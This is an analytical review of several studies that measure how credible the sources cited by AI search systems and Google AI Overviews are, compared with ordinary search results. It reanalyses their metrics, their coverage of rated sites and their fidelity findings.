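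### Do AI Overviews cite better sites than Google's own results?

Two large studies compared the sites that AI Overviews cite with the ordinary results for the same searches, and reached opposite conclusions.

Aral and colleagues ran 11,372 English queries from nine collections of real searches. Almost 90% came from Google's Natural Questions, Microsoft's MS MARCO and Quora. The team searched from seven countries in autumn 2024 and again in late summer 2025, then from 236 more in October and November 2025, which produced 2.8 million sets of results. When a search returned both ordinary results and an AI Overview with links, they used Media Bias/Fact Check to compare the shares of high- and low-credibility sites in each. AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sites and significantly more low-credibility ones.

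Xu and colleagues used trending searches instead. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches from a single location in Virginia, using an automated browser with no search history. AI Overviews appeared for 7,583. The team used the 0-to-1 PC1 scale to score both the cited sites and the links on the first page of results. The average was 0.732 for AI Overviews and 0.611 for the first page. AI Overviews scored higher in all 19 topic categories, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

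Xu and colleagues suggest that their finer scale explains the disagreement. A coarse scale can certainly reverse a result, especially when researchers merge its levels, as Aral and colleagues did with medium and low credibility. Here is an invented example:

| | High | Medium | Low | "Low" after merging | Average (3, 2 or 1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overview | 70% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 2.70 |
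| Ordinary results | 75% | 5% | 20% | 25% | 2.55 |

The AI Overview looks worse after merging, although it cites no site from the bottom group. But the scale can't be the whole explanation, because AI Overviews still did better when Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings, which also have only a few levels.

The two teams also used different queries, in different countries and on different dates, and Google may have changed how it chooses sources between those dates. Nobody has run both sets of queries on the same day and scored them in the same way, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

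### The first link or the whole page

Xu and colleagues' result depends heavily on how many ordinary links they count. The search results pages in their study had about 32 links each, and half of those led to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14.2% of AI Overview citations. Because few people read that far down, the team repeated the comparison within each search using only the first few links.

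| Ordinary links counted | AI Overview sources | Ordinary links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

(The AI Overview figures change slightly because each row includes only searches with at least one rated link on both sides.)

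AI Overviews cite sites that are less credible than the first link or the first three links. The difference is statistically significant but tiny when the comparison is with the first five links, and it is large only when the comparison is with the whole page.

A cut-off treats the third link as fully important and the fourth as worthless, so the team also tried weights that decline gradually:

weight of the link in position r = (1 − ρ) × ρ^(r − 1)

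With ρ = 0.5, each link counts half as much as the one above it. Suppose a page's first three links score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. Their plain average is 0.73, but with weights in the ratio 4:2:1 the average is 0.86, because the best link comes first. On the real data, ordinary results scored 0.016 higher than AI Overviews with ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 0.8, where each link counts 80% as much as the one above it, AI Overviews scored 0.021 higher.

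The right weights depend on what people read, both in AI Overviews and among ordinary links. Xu and colleagues weight all of an Overview's sources (a median of eight) equally, even when they compare them with a single ordinary link. Readers may notice only the first two or three sources in an Overview, so a fair test would apply position weights to both the Overview's sources and the ordinary links.

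SourceBench has the same problem, because it grades only Google's top five results. Jin and colleagues sensibly chose five because users tend to click near the top and AI answers usually have about five links. But Google's seventh place is based only on those five results. If ordinary search results in SourceBench get worse down the page, as they do in Xu and colleagues' data, grading thirty would probably lower Google's rank.

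### The sites that drop out

Aral and colleagues found ratings for only 20.8% of ordinary search results, about the same share as for AI Overview links, so their comparison covers about a fifth of the links.

Xu and colleagues had ratings for 48.6% of first-page links, compared with 60.4% for AI Overviews, which is still not enough to settle the question. If the unrated AI Overview sources deserved an average of 0.50 and the unrated ordinary ones 0.67, the overall averages would be equal:

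AI Overviews: 0.604 × 0.732 + 0.396 × 0.50 ≈ 0.64

Ordinary results: 0.486 × 0.611 + 0.514 × 0.67 ≈ 0.64

There is no particular reason to expect the unrated ordinary sites to be better, since many are on social platforms. The calculation shows only how much the published gap depends on unrated sites.

Even on the same scale, the gap can also change depending on which sites are rated. Xu and colleagues compared PC1 with three other measures, each time using only links that both measures covered.

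| Second measure | Gap on PC1 | Gap on the second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check factuality | +0.133 | +0.106 |
| Ratings by Jana Lasser and colleagues | +0.008 | +0.013 |
| Reliability estimated from links between news sites | +0.005 | −0.007 (not significant) |

A positive gap favours AI Overviews. The two gaps in a row use different scales and can't be compared directly, but the gaps in the PC1 column can. In that column, AI Overviews' advantage falls from 0.133 to 0.008 or less solely because the comparison covers different sites. The ordinary results' PC1 average also rises, from 0.608 to about 0.8, which suggests that the two smaller samples leave out many low-scoring sites, probably including social platforms. Much of AI Overviews' advantage may therefore come from citing fewer social media posts, and the news sites they cite may be similar in quality to those in ordinary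 results.

The first two alternative measures are also less independent of PC1 than they look, because PC1 combines ratings from the same sources. Only the measure based on links between sites, which is built differently, shows no significant difference.

For medical questions, the evidence favours ordinary search results over AI Overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) grades each cited page rather than relying on one rating for a whole site. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of its questions, and the pages they cited scored lower than ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. They cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more, and academic and government sources less, and they included only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for health, with AI Overviews scoring 0.737 against 0.645, but they compared AI Overviews with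 the whole results page and used ratings designed for news. An AI Overview may therefore give worse sources to someone with a medical question who would otherwise have opened the first few results, but better ones to someone who would have scrolled down to a Facebook post.

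## What the measurements have found

The largest gap between adjacent ranks in SourceBench is between first and second place. The table shows Jin and colleagues' full ranking alongside the closest match among the ten models in CiteTrace.

| SourceBench system | Score | Closest CiteTrace model | Citations to unsuitable sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | GPT-5 | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 24.8% |
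| Gensee | 81.8 | None | |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | None | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% |
| Exa | 80.1 | None | |
| Google Search | 79.9 | None | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | Gemini 3 Flash | 33.5% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | Perplexity Sonar | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | None | |
| Tavily | 78.3 | None | |

Both teams ranked GPT-5 first even though they used different questions, rules and judges, so its lead is the best-supported ranking result so far. GPT-5 may lead because it cites official institutions more often, and blogs and social media less often, than the other models do. In Seo and colleagues' data, 41.8% of its citations were to official institutions and 5.3% were to blogs and social media, compared with 17.5% and 29.2% for the ten models combined.

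The SourceBench and CiteTrace rankings agree much less below Grok. Claude Sonnet is 2.7 points ahead of Perplexity in SourceBench but slightly behind it in CiteTrace, where every model from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity falls between 30.0% and 33.5%.

Gensee's third place should be interpreted with particular care because the senior author has a link to the company. Jin and colleagues credit the result to Gensee's relevance score, the highest of the twelve. They add that Gensee, unlike Exa and Tavily, has a "Deep Search" mode that reasons about a query while searching. If they used that mode, they compared a tool that plans its searches with two that don't. An outside group could check the result with the 65 public questions.

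### Why Perplexity comes first elsewhere

Vykopal and colleagues ranked four chat assistants by the share of their sources with good credibility ratings. Perplexity ranked first and GPT-5 last.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Sources per answer | Answers citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
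| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Part of the reversal comes from the metric. Very few of either system's sources had low credibility, and most of the gap is in medium-credibility sources, which make up about 27% of GPT-5's sources and 13% of Perplexity's. A rating for a whole website also ignores relevance and tone, which are Perplexity's weak points in SourceBench. Its objectivity score, 3.62, is the lowest of the twelve. On domain authority, the SourceBench metric closest to a site rating, Perplexity rises from tenth to fifth. But GPT-5 is still first on that metric, so the difference in metrics can't explain the whole reversal.

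The questions also favoured Perplexity. Vykopal and colleagues asked about claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and they counted fact-checking sites as credible. Those sites accounted for 35.3% of Perplexity's citations and 23.6% of GPT-5's. There is no equivalent set of sites for someone choosing a laptop.

GPT-5 also cited far more pages. At these rates, a typical GPT-5 answer had about 14 credible sources and a typical Perplexity answer had about five. A link opened at random is more likely to be credible in a Perplexity answer, but GPT-5 gives readers more credible sources to compare.

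The most important reason for the reversal may be the interface. Vykopal and colleagues used the assistants' websites, where GPT-5 decides whether to reason before answering. It did so in only 58 of 600 conversations, and in those 85.8% of its sources were credible, almost the same as Perplexity's 86.3%. OpenAI's developer version of GPT-5 reasons by default. Jin and colleagues don't report their settings, but if they used the default, the two studies tested quite different systems under the same name. Perplexity's website may also run a different model from the Sonar Pro that SourceBench tested. Running the same 100 claims through both interfaces would show how much of the reversal the interface explains.

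None of these rankings covers the newest models. In Wilde and colleagues' test of models from spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had better sources than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI may no longer lead. However, that test scored only the type of source and state control. The official SourceBench leaderboard accepts new systems, so newer models could be compared more directly with GPT-5 there.

### Do better pages come with better answers?

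Jin and colleagues conclude that the quality of web sources "highly affects" the quality of answers. They base this on a comparison of nine systems on two of the datasets behind SourceBench. For HotpotQA, they counted how often an answer exactly matched the answer key. For DebateQA, they measured how well answers covered the range of opinion and how often the answers acknowledged that the question was disputed.

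The tables comparing these results with source quality use each system's overall source scores, so the HotpotQA table compares answers to 20 questions with pages cited for all 100. Jin and colleagues report separate source scores for each type of question elsewhere in the paper, which allow a proper comparison. The table below gives the correlations, where a positive number means that systems with better pages tended to give better answers.

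| Answer measure | Overall source score | Source score for the same questions | Same questions, without GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact HotpotQA answers | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Range of opinion in DebateQA | 0.62 | 0.17 | −0.53 |
| Acknowledging the dispute in DebateQA | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.78 |

On HotpotQA, page quality was related to answer accuracy only because of GPT-5, which had both the best pages and the most correct answers. There was no relationship among the other eight systems. On DebateQA, systems with better pages were less likely to acknowledge the dispute. With only nine systems, even a correlation of −0.75 could reflect a few companies' writing styles, so it doesn't show that good pages make a model overconfident.

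The paper's odder finding, that better author scores went with worse HotpotQA answers, is just as fragile. The correlation calculated from the printed scores is 0.41 when GPT-5 is included and about −0.35 when it is excluded.

The HotpotQA answer scores are also very low, from 18.3% for GPT-5 down to 5.0% for GPT-4o. Those percentages match 11 and 3 correct answers out of 60, perhaps from three runs of the 20 questions. The scores are probably so low because of exact matching, which marks "It's the Bear River, in Michigan" wrong if the expected answer is "Bear River". Exact matching therefore partly measures how tersely a system writes.

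A deeper problem is that a model may be able to answer correctly without searching. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Google results with five AI search systems. One test asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. GPT-4o, which could choose whether to search, got every capital right without searching. Google's AI Overviews cited about six pages per answer but gave Atlanta, the capital of the American state of Georgia, as the capital of the country.

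Recent events gave the opposite result. When Kirsten and colleagues used searches trending that day, GPT-4o covered the main points worst. When people were searching for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, its answer was that he was alive. A fair test of whether sources improve answers would therefore use facts too new for the model to have learned. It would also keep the model fixed and vary only the pages, with good ones for half of the questions and poor ones for the rest.

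### Suitable pages, unfaithful answers

A good source is of limited use if the answer misreports it. In CiteTrace, the models with the most suitable sources were often the least faithful to them. GPT-5 had 8.0% unsuitable sources and 42.3% fidelity failures, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 30.1% unsuitable sources and 12.3% fidelity failures. Averages by company show the same pattern.

| Company | Unsuitable sources | Fidelity failures |
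|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.7% | 43.8% |
| xAI | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 30.5% | 28.2% |
| Anthropic | 31.3% | 12.9% |
| Google | 31.4% | 31.9% |

Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off that every model faces. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two failure rates is −0.67. But the models come from only five companies, and Google doesn't fit the pattern, because it cites unsuitable sources as often as Anthropic does and has more than twice as many fidelity failures. Nothing in the data suggests that a company would have to accept more failures of one kind to reduce the other.

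Seo and colleagues also say that the three kinds of failure in CiteTrace (alignment, suitability and fidelity) are independent of each other. If so, the share of citations that fail on all three should be

0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271 ≈ 0.42%

The observed share is also 0.42%. But three kinds of failure can match this product even when pairs of them are related, and the paper's other figures show that one pair is. Fidelity failures make up 30.6% of citations, and 22.2% of citations fail on fidelity alone, so 8.4% fail on fidelity and something else. The equivalent figures are 7.3% for suitability and 2.9% for alignment. The share that fails on both fidelity and suitability is then

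(8.4 + 7.3 − 2.9 + 0.42) / 2 ≈ 6.6%

Independence would give 8.3%. Put another way, answers were unfaithful to about 33% of suitable sources and only 24% of unsuitable ones.

Some of this may come from how the team collected the sentences. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, it took the two sentences around each link, which can include claims that belong to another link. However, the pattern also appears among these three companies, whose sentences were collected the same way. OpenAI has the most suitable sources and the most fidelity failures, and Perplexity has the fewest of both.

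Official pages may also be harder to represent faithfully. A blog post about Covid-19 often contains a sentence that a model can repeat, while a government page may contain a table from which the model has to work out an answer. GPT-5's calculation from the CDC's estimates got the lowest fidelity mark for this reason. The released CiteTrace data could be used to compare a single model's fidelity on official pages with its fidelity on blogs. If the gap remained within one model, the type of page would be a likely cause.

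Xu and colleagues come to a different conclusion about Google's AI Overviews. They say that source quality and fidelity are largely independent, so better sources alone won't fix unsupported claims. The point about better sources is reasonable, since 11.0% of the claims lacked support even though the average source was fairly credible. But the paper doesn't report a test of whether source quality and fidelity are independent. The only correlation with fidelity it gives, about 0.31, is for how often AI Overviews appear on each topic.

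Its figures by topic suggest that faithful claims and credible sources tend to occur together. The five topics with the most faithful claims were health, politics, science, business and hobbies, and all five were among the six with the most credible sources. Technology and shopping were low on both. This might only mean that some topics are better documented than others, so it would be more useful to compare AI Overviews on the same topic.

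Vykopal and colleagues found no trade-off either. They split each answer into small factual statements, picked out the most relevant passages from the cited pages, and had a language model decide whether those passages supported each statement. Perplexity had the most credible sources and the highest share of supported statements, at 86.0%. GPT-5 had the least credible sources but came second on support, at 84.5%. Qwen Chat came last on support, at 74.1%, despite having the second most credible sources.

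GPT-5 looks much more faithful in this study than in CiteTrace, partly because the two measure different things. CiteTrace fails a link if that page doesn't support the sentence, even if the next link does, which matters most to a reader who opens only one link. Vykopal and colleagues counted statements, so an unnecessary link had little effect on the score if another source contained the evidence. Their measure is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the answer has any support.

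Their study also found that Qwen Chat seldom cited low-credibility sites, but in the answers where it did, about 60% of the factual statements relied on them.

### The search tool or the model?

If a system cites poor pages, its developer can change the search tool or the model that uses it. Jin and colleagues' DeepSeek experiment varied both. These are the scores that the paper's main formula gives:

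| DeepSeek version | With Tavily | With Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 79.0 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning | 85.6 | 83.4 |

These scores put the reasoning model with Tavily first, while the paper's own totals put the non-reasoning model with Gensee first. Neither order means much, because the experiment was small. Jin and colleagues don't say how many pages they graded, but their averages allow a good guess. An average of whole marks has to equal a whole number divided by the number of pages. All eight averages for the non-reasoning model with Tavily fit 69 pages (relevance, for example, is 261/69 = 3.783), and the other three combinations fit totals between 58 and 78. If page scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between two combinations is about

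10 × √(1/70 + 1/70) ≈ 1.7 points

The gap of 0.2 points at the top is therefore meaningless, and the 2.0 points that the reasoning model loses when switched from Tavily to Gensee could also be chance. The two large differences are more believable. Switching from Tavily to Gensee added 6.4 points with the non-reasoning model, and switching to the reasoning model added 6.6 points with Tavily. Making both changes was no better than making one.

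The team's trace of one laptop query suggests how reasoning helped. The non-reasoning model used Tavily results that each covered only one requirement, while the reasoning model identified what was missing and used Tavily to search again. Gensee may do something similar inside the tool, which would explain why a reasoning model added little to it. If so, checking the first results and searching again matters more than whether the model or the tool does it.

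Seo and colleagues put more weight on the search tool. They compared models from the same company, assuming that these share a search system, and found that the company accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability between the ten models. This figure needs two qualifications, because on its own it suggests that the model hardly matters.

The company explains 96% of the differences in suitability *between models*, but those differences make up only about 4% of the variation across all the citations. The rest is variation among each model's own citations. The question and the pages available for it probably matter far more than the company does.

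A company's models share a search tool, and the same people train them, often on similar data and with similar ideas about what a good source is. OpenAI's low rate could come from its search index, from training that rewards official sources, or from both. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini differ by 6.3 percentage points on suitability, even though Seo and colleagues assume that they use the same search system. By comparison, the averages for Anthropic, Google and Perplexity are within a point of each other.

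The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. In CiteTrace, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4.1 Fast had almost the same share of unsuitable sources (24.6% and 24.8%). Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had a slightly higher share of unsuitable sources than Sonar (31.5% against 30.0%) but a lower rate of fidelity failures (18.0% against 34.1%). It also cited half as many pages, and because it is a "Pro" model, it may differ from Sonar in size as well as reasoning.

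GPT-5's website gave the opposite result. When it thought before answering, 85.8% of its sources were credible and 0.4% had low credibility, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% when it didn't. The difference in credible sources appeared in all five subjects that Vykopal and colleagues tested, from about 10 points on local claims to 22 on climate change, so an uneven mix of subjects can't explain it. But GPT-5 chose when to think, and may have done so on claims for which good sources were easier to find. With only 58 such conversations, the comparison can't rule this out.

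These results are compatible if reasoning improves the choice of pages only when the model can reword its query or search again. A model that reasons about a fixed list of results can still use those pages more carefully, but it can't cite pages outside the list. To test this, a developer could run the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and off, and limit it to one search in half of the runs.

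### Are the best pages buried?

Jin and colleagues also checked what share of each system's sources appeared in the first five pages of Google's results. For most systems, it was well under half.

| System | Sources also in Google's results | SourceBench rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 55.5% | 12 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 40.0% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0% | 11 |
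| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29.7% | 2 |
| Gensee | 28.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0% | 8 |

They report that GPT-5, the best system, had the lowest overlap and Tavily, the worst, had the highest. They infer from this that AI search finds high-quality evidence "buried" beneath the results of a simple keyword search.

The systems between those two don't support the inference. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had very low overlap but ranked eighth and ninth. Among the nine systems in the table, the correlation between overlap and source score is −0.34, or about −0.05 without Tavily. Google's top five results also scored slightly higher on relevance than GPT-5's sources, which would be surprising if a simple search missed most of the good pages.

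Low overlap is normal even between two runs of the same search engine. When Kirsten and colleagues ran their queries twice, about two months apart, the two sets of ordinary Google links overlapped by only 45%, and for AI Overviews the overlap was 18%. A page missing from Google's results on the day of the check might have been there a month earlier, or Google might have listed a different page from the same site, so its absence doesn't show that it is a valuable source Google overlooked.

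Kirsten and colleagues found that AI search uses sites outside the usual results. On average, 53% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results and 27% from its top 100. But the wider search didn't cover more ideas. They used a language model to list the main concepts for each query, then checked how many each system mentioned. Ordinary results and Gemini each covered 78%, while GPT-4o with optional search covered 71%. The first five ordinary results were usually enough for good coverage. On vague queries, where the systems agreed least, ordinary results covered more concepts than AI Overviews. The study didn't rate credibility, so the extra pages could have been more trustworthy.

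Xu and colleagues provide a more direct test by scoring AI Overview sources separately according to whether the site appeared on Google's first page. About 30% of the domains didn't, and these averaged 0.757 on the 0-to-1 credibility scale, slightly higher than the 0.724 average for the others. Social platforms may account for some of the difference, since they supplied 18.5% of the references that were on the first page and only 3.4% of those that weren't.

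Google's first link averaged 0.777 in the same study, higher than either group, although that figure covers a somewhat different set of searches. So for everyday trending topics, the most credible source is often the easiest to find. Lower-ranked pages may matter more for difficult questions, where a good answer depends on several searches. Jin and colleagues could test this by grading every result on Google's first five pages for the HotpotQA questions and checking how far down the best ones ranked.
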